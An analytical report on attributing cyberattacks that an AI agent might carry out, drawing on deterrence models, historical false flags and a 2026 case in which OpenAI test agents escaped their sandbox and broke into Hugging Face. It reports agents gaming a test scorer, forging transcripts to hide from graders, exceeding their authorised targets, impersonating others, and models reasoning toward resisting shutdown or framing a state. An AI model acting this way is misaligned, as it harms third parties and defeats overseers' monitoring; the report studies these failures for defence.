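Finding the tools removes suspicion from the criminals and puts most of it on the state. The probability that the AI is responsible also rises slightly, from 5% to 7%, because the tools fit an AI imitating the state as well as they fit the state itself. A defender who needs to be 75% sure would not have punished the state before finding the tools, but would now. So with these numbers, the disguise helps an AI that wants the state punished more than one that only wants to avoid suspicion.

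One good log is then enough to reverse the result, and the same defender would no longer punish the state. But this depends on the 5% probability that investigators gave the AI at the start. If they had given it zero and divided the rest between the state and the criminals in the same proportions, they would be 94% sure of the state after finding the tools. The log would not change that figure, because 50 times zero is still zero and the log is equally unlikely for the state and the criminals. Any further evidence would also leave the AI's probability at zero, even if the AI were responsible.

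Giving the AI even a very small prior probability of being responsible is far better than giving it none. Investigators who started at one in a thousand would put that probability at only about 7% after seeing the log. A second, independent record of the same strength would raise it to about 79%.

Officials who have never thought seriously about loss of control will probably leave AI off their list of suspects, which gives an AI attack a prior of zero even if they never decided it was impossible. They can add a suspect later, when the evidence fits none of the others, but Bayes' rule doesn't specify when to do so. They would also have to be looking at the log, and investigators who don't suspect an AI have little reason to ask for one.

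Dam (2026) notes in *First Attack, Final Offensive* that both of Baliga's models assume the players are known. Dam studies a different decision, in which an agent has found another nearby and must strike it, collaborate with it or do neither, without knowing who else is there. Suppose the agent picks the option that looks best when it counts only known players. That option is sure to remain best, whatever else the agent believes, only if the probability that an unseen player will act is below some threshold. If the agent assumes nothing about unseen players, the threshold is always under one half. In one of Dam's examples, striking the known neighbor looks clearly best because the neighbor is certain to keep attacking. The threshold in that example is about 45% over a short horizon but only about 4% over a long one.

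Those percentages do not apply to Washington and Beijing, because Dam's agents care only about surviving and the thresholds allow for the worst that unseen players could do. But the result shows why strong evidence against a known enemy may not be enough to justify a strike.

### The case for holding back

Governments can announce in advance how they will respond to attacks, and Baliga and colleagues work out the best policy for a defender who can commit to one. Under that policy, the defender punishes more harshly after some signals than it would if it decided case by case, and may punish less after some ambiguous ones. In one of their examples, a defender who decides case by case retaliates half the time, whether the evidence is middling or strong, and the attacker strikes at every opportunity. A defender who commits in advance never retaliates on middling evidence but does so three-quarters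 of the time on strong evidence. Attacks become less frequent, which makes middling evidence more likely to be a false alarm.

*The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, published in The National Interest, advises policymakers to retaliate aggressively when an attack is clearly attributable and to commit to restraint when it isn't. It warns of a scenario in which Iranian hackers steal American fighter plans through a server in China. Washington blames Beijing and disables Chinese military networks. Beijing thinks the accusation is a pretext and attacks the power grid around Washington, and the conflict escalates to missiles.

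Not retaliating works well against an AI that wants a state punished, because it removes most of the AI's reason to attack. It also keeps China available as a partner if the attacker turns out to be an AI. It works less well against an AI that only wants time, since officials may spend weeks unsure who attacked. But they can still isolate infected machines and ask AI companies for their logs in the meantime.

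Washington's policy of holding back when the evidence is unclear has a drawback, because a state that knows about it has a reason to make the evidence unclear. Baliga and colleagues expect the loss of deterrence to be limited, because the defender punishes clear cases more severely. That is easier to accept for stolen blueprints than for a winter blackout that kills people, when a president might abandon that restraint within days, as an AI could still hope.

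Better attribution often helps. In the game, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, and so does detecting more attacks if the defender identifies the new ones correctly. But two kinds of improvement can backfire. One is detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute. In an invented example, Iran learns to detect every Israeli attack but mistakes many of them for Saudi ones. Iran then loses confidence in its judgments and stops retaliating, so Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack whenever they can.

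Refining evidence that was already good enough to act on can also make attacks more likely. Suppose American analysts discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. When an attack comes from North Korean servers but lacks that code, the analysts wonder whether it is a false alarm, and the United States retaliates less often. In Baliga and colleagues' example, North Korea's probability of attacking rises from one quarter to one third.

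Developer logs could create a similar problem. Suppose investigators expect to find a log in half of all attacks by AIs and in 1% of other attacks, which keeps the ratio of 50 to 1. If they look and find nothing, the probability that the AI in the worked example is responsible falls from 7% to about 4%, and the probability for the state rises to 91%. But an agent running on stolen computers may leave no log with any developer. Logs are still well worth having, provided that investigators know which agents the logs would miss. The two warnings also assume that attackers know what the defender can detect, and an improvement that attackers don't know about can only help the defender.

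### Does deterrence apply to an AI at all?

The attack rule assumes a player that weighs its gains against the risk of punishment. Defenders can delete an AI's copies or cut off its computing power, but this is a weak threat to an AI whose developer was about to shut it down. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) examines a misaligned AI that can either accept the possibility of shutdown or confront humans to remove it. For almost all goals, the best policy is to prevent the shutdown. Accepting the risk can be the better choice if the AI would lose enough by confronting humans, but sufficiently far-sighted agents still choose confrontation. This result describes an ideal planner, and existing agents may not plan this way.

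Researchers disagree about whether threats could work on real systems. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, by three authors at Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that a rogue AI would have unfamiliar motives and might be impossible to deter or threaten. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* raises the opposite possibility, because defenders who had captured an attacking agent, or had a similar system, could test how it responds to provocations and defenses, which they cannot do with a foreign leader. Such tests would be of little use if someone could update the agent afterward.

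In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) approach the question as criminologists, using the AI incidents of 2026. The theories that best fit those incidents concern opportunities, blocked goals and failures of organizational control. They also draw an analogy from research on deterrence, citing experiments in which penalizing a model for its visible reasoning made that reasoning harder to monitor. If penalties for attacks worked the same way, an agent could learn to hide better. Lemieux and Abouzeid also cite Nerantzi and Sartor's legal argument that deterrence-style measures should apply to harm by autonomous AI.

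An AI that threats cannot deter might still avoid a plan it expects to fail. If it would attack only to get China punished, and it believes Washington will not punish China on ambiguous evidence, it has no reason to attack. The AI would have to plan ahead and understand American policy, but it would need to do that to mimic China deliberately anyway. American restraint would not prevent attacks by an AI that is not trying to get anyone blamed, but it could still keep Washington from wrongly punishing China for them.

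## How do investigators identify an attacker, and how have disguises failed?

Real investigators don't have exact figures like those in the worked example. They collect clues that vary widely in quality, test several explanations against them, and usually end up with a degree of confidence rather than proof.

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide attribution into three levels. On the technical level, analysts establish how the intruders got in and what they did. On the operational level, they work out what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker could have run it. On the strategic level, senior officials decide who was responsible and why. Investigations don't always follow that order, because an intelligence tip sometimes arrives before anyone has found an infected computer. Certainty tends to fall as the questions become more political. For example,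 analysts may learn from a log file how malicious software entered a power company's network, but not what the attacker wanted.

### From the infected machine to the people behind it

An investigation usually begins with an indicator of compromise, a trace that reveals an intrusion. It may be an internet address with a history of malicious use, the digital fingerprint of a known malicious program, or a sequence of actions that analysts have seen before. Investigators then ask how the intruder got in and what it was looking for. A search for credit card numbers suggests thieves. Ouroboros, an espionage operation that came to light in 2014, used software that searched for "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", which suggests an intelligence agency.

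Attackers also need servers from which to send instructions and to which they can copy stolen files. They often reuse these servers to save money and effort, so a shared server can link an unsolved attack to an older one whose culprit investigators already know. Renting a server may leave registration records with the company that owns it, and a server that belongs to the attacker can reveal the attacker's location.

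An attacker's working hours and code provide more clues. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, they pointed out that the officers' systems stopped checking for instructions at lunchtime, overnight and on weekends, Shanghai time. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people had written Stuxnet and the spying program Duqu, because the two shared important modules whose code was not widely available. Attempts to hide traces are also informative, because hiding them takes time and an intruder who does it probably fears being caught.

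At the operational level, analysts ask what the attack must have required. Stuxnet's developers needed detailed knowledge of Iran's centrifuges and some of the same machines to practice on. Rid and Buchanan thought it unlikely that anyone but a government could have tested it. Skilled AI agents weaken this reasoning, but it still has some force when an attack needs physical equipment, which an agent running on stolen computers would have trouble getting.

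Motive shortens the list of suspects when only a few governments care about the target. But judging motive takes regional and political knowledge that technical analysts often lack, and prejudice can distort the judgment. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack to Shia activists at home and assume that Iran gave the orders, although the evidence doesn't show it. American investigators who found Chinese tools after a blackout during a quarrel over Taiwan would be similarly tempted to blame the Chinese government.

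Secret sources can help identify an attacker when forensic evidence is not enough. American officials discovered a large espionage campaign in 1998, which they called Moonlight Maze, in which intruders copied files from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities. The traces on the computers were not enough to identify the intruders, so a military task force also used intercepted communications, human informants and old overhead photographs of suspect buildings, which it checked for newly installed communications equipment. The combined evidence allowed it to attribute the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Few private companies have comparable sources, which is why Rid and Buchanan think only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with confidence.

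Investigators sometimes identify an attacker by tracing one person involved. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike connected a hacker's online nickname to a man named Chen Ping and found his photo album on the web. Details in the pictures led the researcher to a building in Shanghai that housed a unit of the Chinese army. An AI agent posing as a Chinese unit would have no personal photos, and investigators would find no person to connect to the unit.

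### Which clues an impostor can copy

| Evidence | What it may show | How easily an impostor can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours and language | Time zone, nationality | Easily |
| Widely available tools | Little on its own | Easily |
| Rare, unpublished code | A common author or supplier | Only with access to the code |
| Infrastructure | Links to earlier operations | With difficulty, unless the impostor controls the suspect's own servers |
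| Choice of targets | Motive | Easily, but the impostor may have to attack things it doesn't want |
| Officials' private communications | Who gave the order | With great difficulty |

Rid and Buchanan call working hours easy to fake and language relatively easy, though investigators still rely on both. The other ratings are inferences from what an impostor would have to control. An AI that breaks into an American power company can leave whatever traces it likes there, but the evidence that Chinese officers planned the attack would have to be in China. In a real operation, people ask for approval, report problems and write up results, and a foreign intelligence agency may intercept some of these communications. A forger in the fabricated intelligence variant would try to fake them, which requires far more than copying a hacking group's tools.

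### Four attackers who looked like someone else

Investigators first attributed the 1998 break-ins known in the United States as Solar Sunrise to Iraq, though there was no known attempt to frame anyone. That February, intruders broke into unclassified American military computers while the United States was sending forces to the Persian Gulf in a dispute with Iraq over weapons inspections. Some of the connections came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. Because of the timing, officials suspected that Iraq was trying to disrupt the deployment. The FBI traced the connections through a chain of relay computers and, about three weeks after the first alarm, searched the homes of two teenagers in Cloverdale, California. Israeli police arrested their 18-year-old mentor, Ehud Tenenbaum, in March.

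This is the closest historical parallel to unintended misattribution. Iraq came under suspicion partly because the teenagers had relayed their connections through other countries, as hackers commonly do, and partly because of the crisis. The suspicion was serious, but it did not lead Washington to strike Iraq.

The attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics was a false flag. On February 9, during the opening ceremony in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware knocked out the Games' website, Wi-Fi and parts of the ticketing system. Analysts found features in the malware that resembled the work of North Korean hackers and fragments that resembled Chinese code. North Korea's motive was puzzling, since Kim Jong Un had just sent his sister to attend the ceremony. Russia had a clearer motive, because Olympic officials had punished it for doping by barring its team from competing under the national flag.

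About two weeks later, the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence officials blamed Russian military intelligence and believed it had tried to implicate North Korea. In March, researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that a hidden label describing the programmers' tools was forged. It matched a North Korean program but contradicted the rest of its file. An analyst at another company, FireEye, found links between the attackers' infrastructure and Russian attempts on American state election systems in 2016. In October 2020, 32 months after the attack, the US Justice Department charged six officers of the unit that had cut the power in Ukraine in 2015.

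Turla, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russia's security service, the FSB, went further than imitation and took over another group's operation. It used hacking tools that Iranians had written and, in some cases, the servers the Iranians ran them from. In November 2017, British officials described two of the tools as Turla's own. Nearly two years later, in October 2019, British and American agencies announced that the tools were very likely Iranian and that the Iranians almost certainly did not know Turla was using them.

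Investigators identified Turla partly because it probed computers in at least 35 countries for the Iranian tools, which suggested that it knew how they worked but not where all of them were. They also saw that some of the tools were installed from infrastructure associated with the Iranian group and later used from Turla's infrastructure. A victim who found only the tool would have had good reason to blame Iran. But the agencies did not establish that Turla wanted Iran blamed. It may have wanted only the access, with the confusion an incidental benefit.

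Guccifer 2.0 was a disguise that Russian officers adopted after investigators had named them. On June 14, 2016, the Democratic National Committee and CrowdStrike announced that Russian government hackers had broken into the committee's network. The next day, someone using the name Guccifer 2.0 claimed online to have done it alone, posted stolen documents as proof and later said he was Romanian. Outside researchers almost immediately found traces of Russian-language software in some of the documents, and when a journalist questioned him in Romanian, his replies were poor.

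Skeptics could correctly reply that anyone can plant Russian-language traces. American intelligence agencies nevertheless concluded in January 2017, with high confidence, that Russian military intelligence was behind the persona. The indictment of July 2018 added evidence that was much harder to plant. Officers using a server in Moscow had searched the web for several English phrases shortly before they appeared in Guccifer 2.0's first post. Specialists had seen through the persona in about a day, but the government took 25 months to publish evidence this specific.

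The disguise may still have been useful in the meantime. In a debate that September, Donald Trump said the hacker might be Russia, or China, or "somebody sitting on their bed that weighs 400 pounds". A false flag can help an attacker by giving politicians a reason to doubt the analysts, even if the analysts aren't fooled. An AI that only wanted officials to keep arguing could benefit in the same way.

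The attackers could produce the planted clues in Pyeongchang and the Romanian identity themselves. The evidence that exposed them was mostly outside their control, such as the internal consistency of a file, the history of a server and records of web searches in Moscow. If a misaligned agent had been running on its developer's machines, the developer's logs would be evidence of the same kind. Identification can be slow, however. RAND's players learned the truth after one week of game time, while the FBI needed three weeks to find two teenagers who were taking few precautions.

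### Disguises that nobody has discovered

The known false flags are the ones that failed. If Russian officers had framed North Korea perfectly, the Pyeongchang attack would be recorded as North Korean and counted as a successful attribution. The known cases therefore cannot show what share of disguises fail. Rid and Buchanan write that attackers reliably make mistakes, that the perfect cyberattack is as elusive as the perfect crime, and that the most convincing evidence in published cases usually came from an attacker's mistake. But an operation without mistakes would be much less likely to become a published case.

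Secrecy also distorts the record in the other direction, by hiding disguises that failed. An intelligence agency that sees through a disguise by reading a foreign ministry's messages has good reason to keep quiet about it, so some disguises that the public still believes may have fooled no government for long. All three deliberate disguises described above were also the work of Russian services whose operations Western agencies were watching closely, whereas an escaped AI agent would have no history for those agencies to draw on.

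Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution is limited by investigators' skill, the time they have, and the attacker's sophistication. A severe attack attracts the best analysts, so investigators would put far more effort into the blackout than into an ordinary theft. But it also pressures leaders to respond before the analysts have finished.

Publishing the evidence may help, because outsiders can then test it. Companies and institutes that examined different parts of Stuxnet learned much more together than any one of them would have alone. The attacker's reaction can also be informative. After Kaspersky published its findings on Careto, a spying operation that appeared to be the work of Spanish speakers, the operators dismantled it within an hour. The operators of Flame, another program, took nearly two weeks to shut it down. Rid and Buchanan suggest that a slow shutdown may mean a large bureaucracy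 had to approve it. An AI agent could react in seconds, which might look odd for a military unit.

### What an AI company can see

When people use a commercial AI model for an attack, the model's developer can observe things that no victim can. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes such a case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected suspicious use of Claude Code and spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The group targeted technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

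Because the operators worked through its product, Anthropic could study their instructions as well as the attacks. The operators had told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses, and they had split the operation into tasks that looked harmless one at a time. At the busiest moments Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, faster than a person could type. The human operators stepped in mainly to choose targets and approve important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in, and a victim would not have seen them do so.

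This evidence shows convincingly that an AI did most of the work, but it is less useful for identifying who employed the AI. Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only the use of Claude, and its account doesn't explain why it blamed China. The tools offered little help, since the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source software that anybody can download. The targets, the account records or information from a government may have pointed to China, but readers can't check the conclusion.

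Many specialists objected. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, told CyberScoop that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise and that the techniques were all off the shelf. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Anthropic as having "high confidence" in the Chinese attribution, and a consultant who complained that defenders had received no hint of how Anthropic reached it. BleepingComputer asked for technical information and got no answer. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports doubts about how much of the work the AI had done. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hacking groups and their methods, lists the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus".

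China denied the accusation, according to OpenTools' *Anthropic Alleges Chinese Hackers Used AI for Massive Cyber Espionage* (2025). Investigators can learn almost nothing from the denial, because guilty and innocent governments would both issue one. If China were wrongly blamed for a blackout that an AI had caused, its denial would be just as unconvincing. It could offer to open its records, but few governments would let a rival inspect their hacking units, even to avoid retaliation.

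The criticism shows how hard it is for outsiders to check an attribution that rests on a company's private data, though it doesn't show that Anthropic accused the wrong country. If an AI company told Washington that its own model had caused the blackout and that nobody was directing it, some officials would want independent proof before they cleared China. They might still believe the company sooner than the critics believed Anthropic in 2025. Several of those critics suspected marketing, and a company has little to gain from admitting that its product cut off the heating in January.

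A later attribution by the company is easier to assess. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that was automating its operations with AI. The company says its attribution fits public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian hacking group. It cites the group's tradecraft and targets, and an operator who spoke Russian and used the nickname "JackPoterz". The language and the nickname would be easy to fake, so the agreement between several kinds of evidence matters more than either clue alone. All of this evidence concerns human operators, who would be absent if an AI agent had acted on its own behalf.

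### Noisy traces and missing people

The best-documented attack without a person in the loop still left traces of people. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) made the case public on November 16, 2026. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, explains that the evidence came from an exposed server where the attackers had installed a system called exploit_agent. The system looked for flaws in popular web software, wrote attacks against them and launched them without human approval. The server also held stolen data and Russian-language comments, one of which labeled the project a pilot.

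Google did not name a group or a government. Otto reports that its analysts relied on the comments, but language is among the easiest clues to fake. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) cautiously reports that the comments suggest a Russian speaker may have developed the system, operated it, or both. Someone else could have been using a Russian developer's software. Otto's headline more firmly states that Russian-speaking hackers ran the attack. In a crisis, officials might hear the headline before the qualification.

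Markovic reports that Google was describing AI attack frameworks in general, not just this case, when it found that they give up stealth for speed. This agrees with Rid and Buchanan's older point that speed and stealth work against each other. But Google expects the frameworks to become stealthier and more sophisticated as the models improve. Noise also helps defenders notice an intrusion more than identify the intruder. Criminals and suspected Chinese spies already use some of the same open-source frameworks, so a victim can't tell from the framework which of them broke in.

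*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests that AI agents might be hard to link to whoever deployed them because people can't leave clues in steps they no longer perform. If Russian and Chinese hackers both have the same model write their code, the code does little to distinguish them. The study adds that AI could also help defenders combine more evidence and finish an attribution while it is still useful. It lists motives, the location and ownership of infrastructure, and the communications of leaders as clues that would survive even a fully automated attack.

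An experiment from June 2026 supports part of this argument. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) instructed AI agents to imitate five well-known Russian, Chinese and North Korean hacking groups, and ran 20 simulated attacks on two practice networks defended by other AI agents. All ten attacks on the easier network succeeded, and in those attacks between 55% and 80% of the agents' techniques appeared in the public profile of the group they were imitating. They conclude that investigators could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups, and that attribution from tradecraft is collapsing.

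The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. They measure overlap with a public list of techniques, many of which are common to several groups, so an 80% match doesn't necessarily identify one suspect. All five imitations began the same way and differed only later in the successful attacks. On the better-defended network, the agents hardly got far enough to show any differences. Eight of the ten successful attacks also took over the defenders' own management software, which none of the profiles called for. The agents made little effort to hide and wrote no malicious software of their own. An investigator who had seen a few such attacks might start to recognize the AI by these habits, whichever group it was imitating.

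Hackers and AI agents can both read a public profile, but investigators at a large agency also have unpublished code samples, years of server records and intercepts. The experiment gave the agents none of this material to imitate. So AI has probably weakened attribution based on public profiles, which private companies and ordinary victims depend on, much more than the attribution that only governments can do. Hugging Face's failure to identify its intruder in July 2026 fits that pattern, although the intruder, an AI agent, was not posing as anyone.

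An AI acting for itself creates a further problem, because the clues that remain when an attack is automated are mostly about the people who ordered it. If nobody ordered it, investigators will find stolen servers, no clear motive and no conversations about it in Beijing, and they would have to treat the lack of conversations as evidence. In the worked example, the probability that the state was responsible was 88% after investigators found its usual tools. Suppose American agencies would overhear some sign of the plan in 60% of real Chinese attacks of this size, and never if criminals or an AI were responsible. Hearing nothing would then lower the state's probability to 74% and raise the AI's from 7% to 15%.

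That is just enough to stop a defender who needs to be 75% sure, but the figures are invented, and an agency that is worse at intercepting communications would learn less from silence. Intercepts of Chinese officials asking each other who had done it would be much stronger evidence. Analysts would still need time to find and translate them, and to rule out that the officials had staged the conversations for American eavesdroppers.

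## What happened when AI agents broke into real systems in 2026?

Investigators took more than a week to identify the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents had escaped from a test that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was running on its own machines. Neither OpenAI nor the outside researchers who read the agents' transcripts report any attempt to implicate a government. But Hugging Face still had to work out who had sent the agents, as did the officials in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise.

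### A test that got out

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and had tried to keep the test environment off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got onto the internet on July 8 through an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They found login tokens of Hugging Face users exposed online, and between July 11 and 13 they took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one machine to having administrative control in several parts of the network.

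Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain how so many agents became involved. Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave each other messages in the package service, a use OpenAI had never intended. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

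OpenAI had earlier chances to notice what its agents were doing. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about probing of the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move around the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and OpenAI's report gives no reason for that advice.

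The second alert came on July 5, after heavy agent activity crashed the package service. This time responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they knew about. Testing resumed on July 7. Responders had treated the break-in as a security hole to patch. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although responders had found it eight days earlier. The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

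OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Outsiders cannot easily judge how reasonable its decisions were, because the independent assessment did not cover OpenAI's own investigation. But OpenAI clearly had records. In late June its staff correctly identified its own agents as the source of suspicious activity, but they did not suspect those agents when another company reported an attack in July.

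### Five days without a culprit

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous agent framework, apparently built on a tool for security research. The company detected the intrusion with AI-assisted monitoring, then used AI to analyze more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they did not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) also reports the switch.

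Within days, Hugging Face knew that the attacker was an AI, how it had got in and which credentials it had touched. It did not know which model was responsible or who was running it. The attack came from an AI company's test of its own models, and nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face had mentioned that the attacker might be a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated, or a freely downloadable model with no restrictions. Both possibilities suggest a person who wanted to misuse an AI.

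This resembles the problem in the worked example, where investigators left the AI off their list of suspects, so no evidence could persuade them it was responsible. Hugging Face had the AI on its list, but did not mention that an AI might act without anyone's orders. It quickly accepted that explanation once OpenAI came forward, so the omission did no lasting harm. The same omission might have done more harm if made by a government deciding whether to retaliate.

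Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face named no suspect in public. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on July 20, repeats the company's description of an AI agent framework and names no government or criminal gang. This is thin evidence of what people believed at the time, because investigators often keep their suspicions to themselves and somebody else may have blamed a state.

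If nobody mistook the attack on Hugging Face for the work of a hostile state, the circumstances may explain why. Unlike the Solar Sunrise break-ins, it came during no obvious crisis with another country. It also did little damage that the public could see, and Hugging Face announced from the start that the attacker was an AI. None of this would be true of a winter blackout during a dispute over Taiwan.

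### How the two companies found the match

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the breach on July 17, as a customer worried that its own data might be affected. On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI to discover agents breaking into its internal systems. It began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day, but saw no connection to the Hugging Face breach.

The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled two while responding to its own break-in. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) names this as a favorite detail because OpenAI discovered its responsibility while trying to help. While investigating, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI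 announced its role on July 21, nine days after the agents had gained administrative control.

Hugging Face therefore had a clue pointing to OpenAI, but the server name alone was ambiguous. OpenAI might have been another victim whose machines the attacker was using as a relay, or someone might have planted the name. The matching credentials and the shared account made those explanations much less likely, because each company had found them separately. This makes the attribution easier to trust than Anthropic's attribution of the 2025 espionage campaign to China, which rested on evidence only Anthropic had seen.

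Luck also helped, because the July 19 alert came from attacks on OpenAI's infrastructure, which played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after July 13, there would have been no such alert. Hugging Face might still have followed up the server name, or someone at OpenAI might have searched the logs after reading the disclosure, but either could have taken much longer. A misaligned agent that wanted another party blamed would have good reason not to attack its own developer.

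| Question | What Hugging Face said on July 16 | What OpenAI's records added |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of attacker was it? | An autonomous agent framework | About 700 agents working together |
| Which model? | Unknown | Mostly an unreleased research model, plus some agents running GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Who was running it? | Unknown | OpenAI, in an internal test |
| What did it want? | Not stated | To cheat on the test |
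| Had anyone ordered the attack? | Not stated | No, the agents' instructions covered only their assigned targets |

The last row matters most for a government, because proof that an AI carried out an attack does not rule out a state's involvement. A victim's records show what an attacker did, but usually not the instructions the attacker was given. In this case, OpenAI's transcripts contained those instructions and the agents' written reasoning. One agent noted that the user had authorized only the target server and not Hugging Face's systems.

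Hugging Face later published a much fuller timeline. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13. The company recovered them from logs on an outside computer that the agents had used as a base, which it copied while fighting off the intrusion. OpenAI contributed to this timeline, so the July 16 disclosure better shows what Hugging Face could work out alone. The public knew much less about OpenAI's side, as Forlini (2026) pointed out on July 29 in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI did not publish its technical report until August 26.

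### What the transcripts revealed

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analyzed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They found that most agents seemed more interested in how the test was scored than in its solutions. Many were already confident that their tasks had no solution, so they wanted to fool the scoring program. This finding corrects OpenAI's July 21 account that the models had gone after the test's solutions (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face's timeline also concludes that the aim was to steal them.

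Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. An AI model sorted the agents' reasons, and the researchers had no time to check its work in detail, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Even so, the victim seems to have correctly concluded that the agents were cheating on a test but to have been partly wrong about their specific purpose, despite having thousands of the attacker's own log entries. Investigators of a blackout would probably have less evidence, and could easily mistake an agent that shut down a grid as a side effect for one that wanted people to freeze.

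The agents did disguise some of their activity. They worked through the accounts of real Hugging Face users, and one agent chose an account because it looked more established. Another described a malicious change to the company's code as routine diagnostics. Some looked for internet addresses that would pass for home connections. Most of this was meant to get past automated checks. Wijk and colleagues found only rare, weak signs of agents trying to hide from people.

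Hugging Face's disclosure mentions separating real damage from "decoy activity", which suggests that the company thought the attacker was trying to mislead it. Some of the activity may have been intended to do that, but hundreds of agents were also trying things that failed and repeating each other's work, and a victim could mistake that for deliberate decoys.

The stolen accounts could also have pointed investigators at innocent people. Hugging Face's records would have linked some of the attack to users whose only mistake was exposing a token. The agents' base was a computer that an uninvolved customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company. If that customer had been a Chinese university, the trail would have led to China. Misattribution could begin this way by accident, because attackers use whatever machines and accounts they can get.

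Some agents also tampered with the record of their own actions. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, to hide their cheating in case the scoring program read their transcripts. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined, contain output altered this way. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests.

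OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered output in the transcripts it gave the researchers, unless the two accounts refer to different records. The researchers' copy of the message board may also have been altered. By July 19, agents had enough control of the system that stored the board to edit or delete messages, and OpenAI made the copy the next day. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed much, but cannot rule it out. Developer logs were decisive in this case, and an agent with a stronger motive to hide might have damaged them first.

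The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses in their assessment. OpenAI chose the period they could study, June 26 to July 13, and could redact confidential information, though they say any removal that mattered to their conclusions is marked in the text. They could not question the research model that did most of the work in the attack. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search it. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running that model. The researchers saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them, but are not confident they would have noticed.

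They also searched for agents that had considered alerting a human, and found between three and six, none of which did so. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back from parts of it. This case gives investigators no reason to hope that one agent out of hundreds will expose the others.

### Invented people

Anthropic reported finding three incidents of its own in 141,006 evaluation runs, or about one in 47,000. This rate is little guide to how often agents would misbehave in other settings, and at OpenAI a shared message board drew in hundreds of agents at once. But companies now run so many tests that rare behavior will turn up. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the runs that began on July 7. Only a company that has kept its transcripts can search them for incidents that nobody noticed at the time.

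In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that an agent had used invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project during one of its cyber tests.

An agent in the OpenAI case had faced a similar temptation when it found a way to send email and considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access. It posted the idea on the message board. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and the first agent dropped the idea. These are single episodes from two different tests, so they do not show which behavior is more typical.

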